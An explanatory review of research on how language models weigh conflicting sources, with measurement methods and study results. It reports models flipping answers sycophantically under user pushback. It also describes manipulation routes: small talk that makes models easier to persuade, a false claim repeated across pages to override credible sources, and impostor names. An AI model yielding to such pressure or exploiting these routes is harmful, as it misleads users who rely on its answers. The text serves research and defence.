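# How language models decide which sources to trust, and how experiments test it

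## What does it mean to say that a language model has trust heuristics?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly estimating how probable each possible next piece of text is. Much of its input now consists of claims from other sources, such as web pages fetched by a search tool, files from a user, and messages from other models. These claims often conflict, and the answer then depends on how much weight the model gives each source. Trust heuristics are the patterns in this weighting, which researchers have found to be regular enough to measure.

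Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, asked models about a fictional woman named Sarah Kim. A table from an invented records office, the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, gives her date of birth as 14 August 1987. A table from a social media user with a made-up handle gives 15 October 1986. The other rows, including her height and eye colour, are identical. The model must choose which of the two dates is her date of birth.

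The woman is fictional, so no model can have read about her in training, and both dates are equally plausible. A careful human reader would probably trust the registry, because registries record births. To find out which source a model favours, Schuster and colleagues asked the same kind of question with and without the source labels and compared the answers. They also ran each comparison with the tables in both orders, because many models favour a particular position. Any remaining difference comes from the labels.

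A model's prompt is the text it receives, which here consists of an instruction, the tables and the question. Its context is everything it can draw on while it answers, which in a longer exchange also includes earlier messages and retrieved pages. The 13 models in these experiments were open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run such a model and read the exact probability it assigns to each answer.

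### Testimony, cues and vigilance

Testimony is a claim that someone asks others to believe on their word. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) give the example of a person who says she has a seashell in her pocket. She wants you to believe it because she said so, whereas if she took the shell out, you could see it for yourself. Nearly everything in a model's context is testimony. A model with the right tools can recalculate a sum or open another web page, but it cannot inspect a birth certificate in a drawer.

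The source of a claim is whatever the context names as its origin, such as a person, an institution, a website or another model. A cue is any feature of the source or the message that could bear on credibility, such as a job title, a past record or a very precise number. A trust heuristic is a regular way in which a cue changes how much a model relies on a message. The cue need not be a good guide to accuracy. The words "civil registry" probably do go with accuracy about birthdays, and a large follower count is a much more doubtful guide, but a model has a trust heuristic based on either cue if that cue regularly changes its answers.

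The word "heuristic" was used earlier in research on persuasion. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) had students read an interview with a university administrator who argued, for instance, that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night. He gave either two arguments or six, and earlier in the interview he had either praised undergraduates or insulted them. Students who expected to discuss the same topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments, and the administrator's likability made no difference. Students who expected to discuss something else were persuaded more by the likable administrator, however many arguments he gave. In Chaiken's account, a rule such as "experts are usually right" saves effort but leads people to accept some bad conclusions and reject some good ones. Applying the word to a language model requires showing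 only that a cue has a regular effect, not that the model is saving effort.

Epistemic vigilance is the capacity to judge whether a source and its message deserve belief. Sperber and colleagues distinguish it from distrust and consider its opposite to be blind trust. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people can trust one another not to collide because everyone pays some attention to everyone else.

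Vigilance towards the source concerns who is speaking. A reliable informant must be competent, so that she has the information, and benevolent, so that she means to share it. Both depend on the topic and the occasion. In an example from Sperber and colleagues, you can trust Joan on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Keeping track of all this takes effort, and people often fall back on a general impression of the person, sometimes based on very little. Sperber and colleagues cite an experiment by Willis and Todorov in which people judged the trustworthiness of a face after seeing it for a tenth of a second, and their judgments correlated at 0.73 with those others made without a time limit.

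Vigilance towards the content works mainly by checking what the speaker says against what the listener already believes. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and a friend you trust tells you he is 22. Medical training takes too long for both to be true, so you have to either trust your friend less or stop believing that Gil is a doctor.

A reader of the Sarah Kim prompt can be vigilant only towards the source, because the content contains nothing to object to. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, built cases where the content itself reveals a problem. In one, an analyst reports a customer-retention rate from a sample of 2,400, with a 95% confidence interval (a range showing the estimate's uncertainty) only 0.06 percentage points wide. A sample of that size would give an interval more than 50 times as wide. A reader who knows some statistics can reject the figure without knowing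 anything about the analyst.

### How people weigh sources

Experiments on source credibility are much older than language models, and their basic design has hardly changed. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale history students four short articles on current questions, such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. Students read the same text but saw different sources named at the end. Some saw the submarine article attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others saw it attributed to *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper.

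The name of the source made a large difference to students' opinions. The share of cases that moved towards the article's position, minus the share that moved away, was 23.0% with a credible source and 6.6% with a source of low credibility. The name made almost no difference to learning. Students answered 84.0% of the factual questions correctly when the source was credible and 81.5% when it was not, so they had learned what the less credible articles said but were less likely to accept it. Four weeks later, the net shifts in opinion were nearly equal, at about 12% for credible sources and 14% for the others. Hovland and Weiss suggested that readers remembered the content but no longer connected it with its source. The main analysis included only 61 students, all from one course.

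They also noted that, because every article was attributed to a named source, they could not tell whether Oppenheimer's name had made an article more persuasive or *Pravda*'s had made it less persuasive. Experiments on models can easily add a condition with no source, and Schuster and colleagues ran comparisons in which one of the tables carried the note "No source available".

Young children use a different cue, the speaker's past accuracy. Children cannot discover the shape of the Earth or the existence of germs alone, so they have to rely on other people, who sometimes contradict each other (Pasquini et al., 2007). In *Trust in Testimony*, Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004) introduced three- and four-year-olds to two people, one who named familiar objects correctly and one who named them incorrectly. Both people then named objects the children had never seen. Children who had consistently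 identified the reliable or the unreliable speaker preferred the reliable speaker's names for the new objects.

This selectivity has limits. In *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, Jaswal and colleagues (2010) hid a sticker and misled three-year-olds about where it was. The children soon learned to search the other location when the experimenter placed an arrow on the wrong one, but they kept believing her when she told them the wrong location aloud.

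Psychologists disagree about whether adults, too, start from belief. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed people statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. People who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true, which Gilbert took as evidence that the mind accepts a statement first and checks it afterwards. Sperber and colleagues object that the participants had no reason to be vigilant, because a false statement about a Monishna has no consequences for anyone. They cite a later experiment in which the effect disappeared when the statements were ones whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father". The objection seems a good one, and it matters for work on models because how credulous a subject looks can depend on the test materials.

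### In what sense a model is an agent

Philosophers call someone who acts in pursuit of knowledge an epistemic agent. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, adapts the term to AI. It defines an epistemic AI agent as one that pursues epistemic goals, such as acquiring information and avoiding error, without sustained human input, and whose actions shape the body of information that others rely on. A system that runs its own experiments and updates a scientific database would qualify.

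Epistemic agency, in a narrow sense, means reflecting on one's own beliefs and revising them, and some philosophers deny that AI systems have justified beliefs at all. In a broader sense, it means changing what a community knows or how it handles evidence. Marchal and colleagues deliberately set this dispute aside in their definition and judge systems by what they do and how they relate to the world, because the effects on people are the same whether or not there is a belief behind them.

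Experiments on trust heuristics require even less than this. The model only has to have stable, measurable dispositions to rely on some sources more than others. A model that picks between two birthdays meets this requirement if its preferences are stable, even though it pursues no goal of its own and doesn't change what anyone knows. Stability is the harder requirement, because a preference that disappeared when someone reworded the instruction would only reflect the wording of the prompt. Schuster and colleagues reworded their instruction, and in another run replaced the answer letters with numbers. The overall ranking of source types across the models was the same each time.

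Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, likewise borrow distinctions from psychology without assuming that models share the human mechanisms. The most useful distinction is between cue identification, which is whether a model reports a cue correctly when asked about it directly, and cue influence, which is how much its judgment changes when only that cue changes. Comprehension and reliance need separate measurements because a model can name the better source without relying on it, just as the Yale students learned the facts from *Pravda* without accepting its conclusion.

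Many current models also generate intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Remarks about a source in that text are also behaviour that researchers can record, and they can be inconsistent with the answer. Pradhan and Goley found models whose reasoning described a statistic as suspicious but whose answers often still relied on its source. These measurements don't establish whether a model believes anything, so someone who thinks that models only imitate judgment can accept them.

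### Neighbouring subjects

Trust here means a model's reliance on its sources. People's trust in AI is a separate matter and the main concern of Marchal and colleagues, who ask when a person is justified in relying on what a model tells them. The two are connected in practice, because a person who accepts a model's answer also accepts, usually without seeing it, the model's choice among its sources.

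Sycophancy is deference to what the user wants to hear. Pradhan and Goley distinguish it from the failures they study, which follow how credible a source appears. A user who mentions that she hopes Sarah Kim was born in 1986 creates pressure toward sycophancy without changing either table. The distinction is harder to draw when the user asserts a fact, since she is then a source as well. A model might adopt her claim because she is in a position to know or because agreement pleases people, and the answer alone does not show which. Post-training, the stage in which developers train a model that has already learned to predict text to behave as an assistant, complicates this further. It often rewards answers that human raters prefer, and raters may like both agreement and the appearance of rigour.

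In a third kind of case, a document contradicts what the model learned in training. If a web page says Sydney is the capital of Australia and the model answers "Canberra", it may have judged the page unreliable, or it may have a strong memory of the right answer. To rule out the second explanation, Schuster and colleagues used fictional people and places, and had documents contradict each other rather than the model's memory.

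### What a report is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, can be used to calculate how much a report should change a reader's belief. The calculation starts from the prior probability, which is the probability of a claim before the reader sees the report. For Sarah Kim's two possible birthdays, a fair prior is 50% each. Odds are easier to work with. They are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so the prior odds here are 1 to 1.

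The rule multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose, with invented figures, that the registry gives the right date 95% of the time and the social media user 70% of the time, and that a source that is wrong gives the other date. The registry's report multiplies the odds on 1987 by 0.95/0.05, which is 19. The user's contrary report multiplies them by 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. The resulting odds are roughly 8 to 1, so the user's report lowers the probability of 1987 from 95% to 89%.

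Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a claim with probability p are log(p/(1−p)), which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. In natural logarithms, the registry adds 2.94 and the user subtracts 0.85. A source that is right half the time adds nothing, and one that is usually wrong lowers the log-odds of whatever it asserts. Equally strong evidence always changes the log-odds by the same amount, but the change in percentage depends on the starting point. An increase of one unit takes a claim from 50% to 73%, but from 95% only to 98%.

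Simple addition assumes that the reports are independent, given the truth. A second table that only repeats what the same user wrote should add nothing.

Applying the rule also requires knowing how reliable each source is, and nobody has supplied that for the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights. A model that assigns 80% probability to the registry's date and one that assigns 99% may both be reasonable, given different assumptions about registries. Experimenters can call a model's trust too high or too low only if they supply the reliability themselves, as a stated figure or a record of past cases.

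## How is a model's trust in a source measured?

Researchers have measured models' trust by asking them whom they trust, recording how far a source changes their answers, and penalizing them for trusting the wrong partner. These methods can give different results for the same model, mostly because each also measures things other than trust.

### Asking the model

The easiest method is to ask the model which sources it finds credible. Schuster and colleagues showed models two invented sources, such as a newspaper and a named person, and asked which was more credible, without including any conflicting facts in the prompt. They then compared the replies with how the same kinds of source had changed the models' answers to questions about specific people. A model's stated trust is what it says about a source when asked, and its revealed trust is how much it relies on that source when answering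 other questions.

Schuster and colleagues compared the stated and revealed preferences of 13 models for 15 pairs of source types, 195 cases in all. In 139 cases, the stated preference went in the same direction as the revealed one and was significantly stronger. In 38, it was significantly reversed. For example, two models favoured facts from younger people over those from older people, but chose the older people when asked who was more credible. The models also agreed with each other more when asked directly, perhaps because they tend to give the conventional answer to a direct question.

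*Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2025) compares stated trust with two kinds of revealed trust. Each conversation was between two copies of the same model (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or DeepSeek-V3). One copy, the trustee, had to win the trust of the other, the trustor. In some conversations, the trustee made small talk for three turns in one of eight styles, such as humour or compliments. In others, one of six prewritten scripts replaced the small talk. A third method described an existing relationship with the trustee in the trustor's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. There were five of these prompts, each used with and without small talk, which brought the total across the three methods to 24 versions.

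The explicit measure was an 18-item questionnaire that psychologists use to assess trust between partners in close relationships. It covers dependability, faith and predictability. The trustee asked the trustor these questions about itself, such as whether the trustor had found it dependable. The second measure used investment games. The trustor had a budget of $10, $1,000 or $100,000 and could give part of it to the trustee, knowing that the trustee would receive a multiple of that amount and could choose how much to return.

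The third and most implicit measure was persuasion. The trustee argued against the trustor's default answer to one of 434 contentious yes-or-no questions or 1,225 comparisons between politicians. For each question and model, the argument was identical in every version, so only the earlier conversation or the system prompt could make it more persuasive. Buyl and colleagues compared all scores with a control in which nobody had tried to build trust.

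After small talk, GPT-4o and Gemini reported more faith in the trustee on a questionnaire, while DeepSeek's answers barely changed. Investments rose mainly for Gemini, and DeepSeek invested less after small talk when the stakes were high. Persuasion rose with every method. Buyl and colleagues found that small talk alone raised the persuasion rate on the contentious questions by 15.5 to 18.1 percentage points, depending on its style. Adding a system prompt about a mentoring relationship brought the increase to 25.4 points.

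Buyl and colleagues then checked whether the versions that raised one measure most also raised the others most. Results on the two persuasion tasks were closely related, with a rank correlation of 0.88. The questionnaire's correlations ranged from −0.34 to 0.13 with the persuasion tasks and from −0.54 to −0.04 with the investment games. They therefore warn that asking models about trust may be misleading, and suspect the replies mostly reflect social cues and sycophancy. A developer who relied on the questionnaire could miss that a few friendly messages had made a model much easier to persuade.

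None of the correlations between the questionnaire and persuasion is significant at the usual 5% level. With 24 versions, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.4 in size. The correlations also compare ways of building trust, using results averaged over three models, so they don't show that a model which reports more trust is harder to persuade. On average, small talk raised both reported faith and persuasion. The study does show that the questionnaire is a poor substitute for testing persuasion directly.

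### Counting changed answers

A more direct method is to have a source contradict the model and measure the flip rate, the share of cases in which the model changes its answer. The flip rate is easy to understand and needs only the model's final answers, but a model may change its answer for reasons other than trust in the source.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations in which a user pushed back on a model's answer, both with the pushback and with it deleted. They needed the second version because models also change their answers without pressure. If an answer changes in 30% of replays with pushback and 10% without, the pushback accounts for the difference of 20 percentage points. This figure still doesn't distinguish between a model giving up a right answer and correcting a wrong one.

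The wording of the pushback also matters. Some of Huang and Zhang's lines stated the opposite opinion, while others only questioned the answer. The rankings of ten models under the two kinds of line were almost unrelated (average correlation −0.01). GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38.1 percentage points more often than in the control when the user stated a fairly confident opposing opinion, but only 4.7 points more often when the user mildly questioned its answer.

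The flip rate also depends on how sure the model was to begin with. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, describe a flip as crossing a threshold. For a question with one true and one false option, they define the model's margin as

S = log P(true) − log P(false).

The model flips when a source pushes this margin below zero. Suppose a source lowers one model's margin from 2.0 to 0.5 and another's from 0.5 to -0.3. Only the second model flips, so the flip rate makes it look more trusting, although the source moved its margin only about half as far.

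Huang and Zhang found that a confident opposing opinion raised Claude Sonnet 5's flip rate by 25.5 points across all their moral questions, but by 91.7 points on the ten questions where its own answers were most divided. A researcher could therefore double a model's flip rate by choosing questions on which its answers are more divided.

### The log-odds shift

The log-odds shift measures the push itself. If p₀ is the probability of an answer without the source and p₁ the probability after the source endorses it, the shift is

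log(p₁/(1−p₁)) − log(p₀/(1−p₀)).

A shift of 1.25 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 3.5. It raises an answer from 30% to about 60%, making it the most likely answer. The same shift raises an answer from 90% to only about 97%, and the most likely answer stays the same. By Bayes' rule, the model treated the source's report as equally strong evidence in both cases, but percentage points and flip rates would make the source look much more influential in the first.

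Schuster and colleagues measured source preference in percentage points, as the probability of an answer with source labels minus its probability without them. This measure can understate a preference when the starting probability is near 0% or 100%, because it has little room to fall or rise further. The problem is smaller when the two facts are equally plausible, but a model that favours whichever table comes first may still start far from 50%. They found that models with a stronger position bias showed weaker source preferences, as one would expect if the measure missed some of the effect near 0% and 100%.

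*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a source adds a constant amount to a model's log-odds by adding a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that a professor, the user's friend or the user's dog thought a certain answer was correct. In three small models, the average shift in log-odds was roughly the same for starting probabilities between 10% and 90%, although it varied a lot between questions. When the dog had a large effect on a question, the friend usually did too, so a fair comparison of two sources needs to use the same questions for both.

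These models write out their reasoning before answering, so Guo and colleagues could not read the probabilities directly. They estimated them by sampling up to 500 answers for each question and condition. If an answer appears in k of n samples, they estimate its log-odds as

log((k + ½)/(n − k + ½)).

The added halves keep the estimate finite when the answer appears in every sample or in none. They also limit how high the estimate can go. With 500 samples the maximum is 6.9, and an answer that already appears 499 times starts at 5.8, so it can rise by at most 1.1. The method also takes a lot of computation. Testing 800 questions with each of three sources and with no source requires 1.6 million samples per model, and Guo and colleagues limited themselves to models with two to four billion parameters.

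A positive shift doesn't by itself show trust in the source. The dog raised the log-odds of its answer by an average of at least 2 in two of the models, almost as much as the friend. Much of the professor's effect must therefore come from a general tendency to follow suggestions, and only the part of the professor's shift beyond the dog's can reflect trust in professors. Comparing models is also difficult because a more confident model tends to have larger log-odds and so larger shifts. De Marez and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each shift by the spread of that model's margins.

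### The Source Preference Index

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far the model moves towards a source's estimate. Pradhan and Goley use the Source Preference Index for their workplace conversations, in which four sources give conflicting figures:

index = (model's estimate − mean of the others)/(source's estimate − mean of the others).

If the three other sources average 80, the source gives 50 and the model answers 65, the index is (65 − 80)/(50 − 80) = 0.5, because the answer is halfway between 80 and 50. An index of 0 means that the answer matches the average of the other sources, and 1 means that it matches the source's figure. Giving all four sources equal weight would produce an answer of 72.5 and an index of 0.25. At 0.5, the source has three times the weight of each of the others.

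Pradhan and Goley adapted the index from weight of advice, a measure in research on how people take advice. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* describes the usual experiment, in which a person makes an estimate, receives advice and then makes a final estimate. Weight of advice is

(final estimate − first estimate)/(advice − first estimate).

Someone who guesses that two cities are 200 km apart, hears 300 from an adviser and settles on 225 has given the advice a weight of 0.25. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), which reports an experiment on people who received predictions from a statistical model, explains that a final estimate close to the advice is ambiguous without the first estimate. A person who answers 290 may have been influenced by the advice or may have believed 290 all along.

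The Source Preference Index lacks this protection because it uses the mean of the other sources instead of a first estimate. A model that would have answered 65 without reading anything gets an index of 0.5 even if the four sources had no effect on its answer. The index also can't separate trust in one source from distrust of the rest, and it becomes unstable when the sources' estimates are close together. For example, if the other sources average 80 and the source gives 78, a model that answers 75 has an index of 2.5.

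A very precise number might also pull an estimate towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring, without making its source more credible. To check for this, Pradhan and Goley ran a version in which they asked models which source they would rely on most and least, instead of asking for an estimate. The models' choices followed much the same pattern as the index. Asking directly was a useful check because it could fail in a different way from the index.

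### The matched swap

In a matched swap, two sources contradict each other and the experimenter exchanges one attribute between them. Zhang and colleagues did this with the sources' histories of past accuracy. One source supports answer A and the other supports answer B. In one version A's source has the better history, and in the other B's source does, while the claims, the order and the rest of the scenario stay the same. The effect of the swap is

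P(model chooses B when B's source has the better history) − P(model chooses B when A's source does).

If a model chooses B in 75% of scenarios in the first condition and 20% in the second, the effect is 55 percentage points. A preference for answer B, for the second position or for a particular source name raises both percentages, so the subtraction largely removes it. The model's general tendency to follow suggestions also cancels out, because a source supports each answer.

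Zhang and colleagues used separate requests to ask which source had the better history, so that the question could not remind the model to use that history in its choices. Qwen3.8-27B named the better source 99.5% of the time, but the swap had no effect on its choices. A researcher who saw only these answers would have concluded that the model pays close attention to accuracy.

An attribute can still have weight when its swap effect is zero. The swap effect counts choices, so it has the same problem with thresholds as the flip rate. Suppose a model puts the probability of B at 97% for some other reason, such as a more recent date. Giving B's source the better history could then add a full unit to the log-odds but change the choice in only about 2% of cases. Calculating the swap effect in log-odds would fix this, but it would require many more samples or access to the model's probabilities.

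### What a model pays

Economists often measure trust by what people risk, as in the investment games that Buyl and colleagues adapted. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) had models play one such game, the trust game, and measured their trust by how much money they sent.

Sending money can also reflect generosity. Buyl and colleagues note that people sometimes send money even when the partner can't return any. The models they tested invested, on average, between a third and four-fifths of the budget before anyone had tried to gain their trust. The money also exists only in the prompt, so a model may be repeating what people usually do in such games.

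Trust can be measured by how much a model checks a partner's work, which is harder to confuse with generosity. Suppose a model has ten coins, and each check costs one. If it spends five on a partner with no history and two on a partner who has always been right, it has reduced its checking by 60%. A baseline is needed because some models check everything and others almost nothing, whoever the partner is. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) gets this baseline from a version of each model that has no memory of earlier games. A wrong answer from a partner can end the game, so skipping a check carries a risk within the task that answering a questionnaire does not.

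### Why the sources and facts are fictional

If a test uses real facts, the model may already know the answer. What the model has learned about real sources, including their politics and reputation, can also affect which one it trusts. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that models have preferences among real-world sources that can completely override the content, and that these preferences vary with the model, the task and the way the prompt presents the source. A model that favours a real newspaper over a real blogger may be responding to that particular newspaper rather than to newspapers in general.

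Schuster and colleagues therefore invented the sources as well as the facts, and removed any invented names that had a Wikipedia page. For the newspapers, they took common patterns from real American titles, such as "The … Herald", and inserted fictional places. The names still had to sound like newspapers, because the experiment tests what a model associates with that type of source.

This control limits how far the results generalize. Schuster and colleagues point out that real credibility depends on the topic, so their general ranking of source types may not always hold. NASA, for example, has more authority on the moon landing than on most other things. Their conflicts are also between equally plausible claims, whereas real conflicts often involve a likely claim and an unlikely one. They presented everything in tables and in English, and the models had to choose an answer without reasoning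 first. But when the models could also say that the question can't be answered, 11 of the 13 still ranked the sources the same way, so the forced choice doesn't seem to create the preferences.

With fictional facts, a model also has no knowledge it could use to resist a bad source. Guo and colleagues instead used real exam questions and measured each shift from the answers the model gave without a hint. Their results suggest that a source's influence is about the same size over most of the range. If that holds for larger models, a source that decides the answer about an invented birthday will often fail to change an answer the model already knows, even though the model trusts the source just as much.

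## Which kinds of source do models believe by default?

When two sources disagree about an invented fact, language models usually believe institutions over individuals. Schuster and colleagues tested this with 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts and four kinds of invented source: government agencies, newspapers, named individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. Overall, models favoured government most, then newspapers, then named individuals and social media users in no clear order. Each model's preferences were also consistent, so a model that favoured government over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals, also favoured government over individuals.

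All 13 models favoured a table with a named source, even a social media user, over one with the note "No source available". They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. Personal characteristics mattered much less, though most models slightly favoured older people, women and people with academic titles. The preference for women is the opposite of what some studies of people have found.

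These models read English and chose between two facts. *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (Karakaş and Şimşek, 2026) used a different task and found a much weaker pattern in models. Turkish has one past-tense ending that usually presents an event as witnessed or certain and another that usually marks hearsay or inference. Participants completed sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water…", or the same sentence with "the lady next door" as the source. Among answers that used either ending, 75 native speakers chose the more certain one 67.7% of the time after a trusted source and 51.8% after a less trusted one. In the first of three tests on ten models, only two models shifted reliably in the same direction, and one did so in the opposite direction. Many of the models were small and often failed to produce either ending, so the test may partly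 measure how well they write Turkish. Similarly, *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that source labels biased people's judgments of logical fallacies more than models' judgments.

### Repetition can reverse the ranking

Schuster and colleagues also showed models a government agency's table once and a conflicting table from a social media user twice. Every model now favoured the social media user's version. On average, repetition shifted preferences by 30.0 percentage points.

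To find out whether models were following a majority, the researchers put a different user's name on each copy. The shift was only slightly larger, at 33.9 points. When they instead named both users above a single table, the shift was 6.2 points and models still favoured the government agency. Models therefore responded mainly to seeing the same text twice, and much less to a second person agreeing. Under Bayes' rule, the second person should matter more, since only an independent report adds evidence. People make a similar mistake, called the illusory truth effect, when they judge a statement to be more accurate because they have seen it before.

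Models that had favoured a table with a source over one without also usually switched when the table without a source appeared twice. Someone might therefore be able to mislead a model that reads search results by publishing the same false claim on several pages, even if none of them looks credible.

Schuster and colleagues first tried telling models to assess the credibility of the sources and ignore simple repetition. This weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. They then trained one small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answers with and without repetition. The method uses two copies of the model. The teacher stays fixed and sees each conflict without repetition, while the student sees it both with and without repetition and learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Training minimizes

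L = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition ‖ student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition ‖ student with repetition),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term preserves the model's original source preferences, and the second penalizes the student for changing its answer when a table appears twice. A final 200 training steps used only the first term.

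Schuster and colleagues combined the training with a prompt that told the model to consider credibility. The training examples included newspapers and individuals, and the test used government agencies and social media users. When a claim from a government source conflicted with a claim that had no source, the effect of repetition fell 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.55 percentage points. The model kept 72.5% of its preference for government, which fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points. When government and social media sources conflicted, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points, and the preference for government rose from 3.4 to 9.1.

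The results show that a model can learn to ignore repetition, even from kinds of source it did not see in training. They don't show that the method works on larger models or on ordinary web pages, where repeated claims rarely have identical wording. The training also preserves the model's existing preferences among sources, even if those preferences are bad.

### Named outlets and websites

Two early studies asked models to rate real sources, so they measured only stated trust. Yang and Menczer (2024), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, had eight models from OpenAI, Google and Meta rate news outlets. The models' ratings agreed closely with each other (average rank correlation 0.81), less closely with those of human experts (0.59), and showed a liberal bias. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, compared three later models with professional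 rating services and examined which words the models associated with credibility.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, by Khan, Amani and colleagues, compared the sources that 12 models said were better with the sources they favoured in practice. In a separate test, the models chose between two articles with the same meaning but different source names. How closely their choices matched their stated preferences varied widely across models and kinds of source. Larger models generally had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to favour the same sources.

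Khan and colleagues then used real articles about 3,855 news events from AllSides, a website that shows left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same story. The model had to select one of three articles. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets when they could see the names. Hiding the names or swapping them between articles changed the selections, and right-leaning articles were selected more often under the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets. Much of the apparent preference for left-leaning content therefore came from the names. Telling the models not to favour any source made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models that process images as well as text also associate news brands with credibility.

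A model also has to recognize the source. GPT-4.1 Nano favoured Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it saw the full name, but in only 53% when it saw the organization's X handle. Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could exploit this reliance on familiar-looking names. Models were also inconsistent about credentials. They treated an outlet's founding year differently from its age, although both give the same information. GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to favour sources with fewer followers when asked directly, but sources with more followers when choosing between articles.

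Real search results are harder to compare because each website has its own content. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 4,822 requests for products, hotels and academic papers, and let them search the web. A separate model, which could not see where the results came from, judged which of the user's requirements each result met. The study then compared results from different sites that met the same requirements, and rotated each list so that every result appeared in every position.

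All 12 models favoured some sites and avoided others. Every model favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target. Ten favoured Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia. These preferences often outweighed the user's requirements. Song and colleagues looked at pairs of results in which one met one fewer requirement than the other and the model selected only one. When the worse result came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, models chose the worse result at a median rate of 68%. The median rate was 19% when both sites were neutral, and 2% when the worse result came from an avoided site and the better one from a favoured site.

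The judge could have missed real differences between the results, so Song and colleagues also gave the same results different source labels. Every model, in every domain, selected the same content more often when it carried a favoured site's label, so the label itself has an effect. However, choosing a hotel listing is not quite the same as believing a claim. A model might favour Booking.com because it associates the site with easy booking, rather than because it treats the site's descriptions as more accurate.

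### When the only source is a bad one

A model that ranks sources sensibly may still repeat a claim from a bad source when no better one is available. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) studied this in *The SMeL Test*, using documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters. They generated each document in the style of a source such as Encyclopedia Britannica, the New York Times, the forum 4chan or a fan fiction website, and labelled it with a matching web address. The test shows what models do when both the style and the label indicate that a document is unreliable, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the label, because the two changed together.

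In the first task, the only document that answered the question came from an unreliable source. The prompt told the model to ignore untrustworthy sources and to say it didn't know if it had no reliable information. OpenAI's o3 answered anyway in 99.8% of cases when the source was fan fiction. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best but still answered in 71.3%.

The second task added a reliable document with a slightly different figure. When fan fiction contradicted Britannica, o3 failed to give Britannica's figure in 2.8% of cases. Llama 3.3 70B, which does not write out its reasoning first, failed in 33.0%. In the third task, the model had to write a factual summary from two documents that contained different facts about the same subject. Even with a Britannica article available, o3 included the fact from the fan fiction in 48.7% of its summaries.

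The results for o3 suggest that it can tell the sources apart but uses that distinction mainly to choose between conflicting claims, and accepts claims that nothing contradicts. Schuster and colleagues found a related problem when they added the option "Can't be answered" to their questions. Even when neither table had a source, nine of the 13 models gave this option a probability of 20% or less, although they had no basis for choosing either fact.

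Ahdritz and Kleiman also observed failures in the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote before its summaries. In one case, it wrote that a fan fiction document was creative writing and needed corroboration, but then included a grant programme that appeared only in that document. The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to current models.

### Experts, friends and other models

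Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, compared human experts, friends and other language models as sources. They gave four models 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three sets, covering reading comprehension, general reasoning and moral judgment. In the prompt, they also told the models that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other models had all given the same answer. That answer was right half the time for each type of source.

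When nine experts gave the wrong answer to a reading question, the models agreed with them 36.5% of the time, compared with 16.0% when nine other models gave it. Friends had about the same influence as other models. The models got roughly 11% of these questions wrong on their own, so the experts added about 25 percentage points and the other models only about 5. On moral questions, the models agreed with a wrong answer 63.9% of the time when it came from experts and 38.7% when it came from other models.

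Deferring to nine experts is often reasonable, although Bajaj and Tiganj call the models' deference harmful conformity. Each question came in a separate prompt, so the models had no evidence that these experts were right only half the time. For Llama 3.3 70B, the only model whose probabilities were available, nine experts with a wrong answer shifted the log-odds towards it by an average of 7.97. Nine other models produced a shift of 3.70, and nine friends 2.31. If the nine reports were independent, these shifts would match treating each expert as about 71% accurate, each model as 60% and each friend as 56%. That much trust doesn't seem especially credulous, although experts who might share a mistake should get less weight. Deference is harder to defend on the reading questions, where the prompt included a passage that the model could check.

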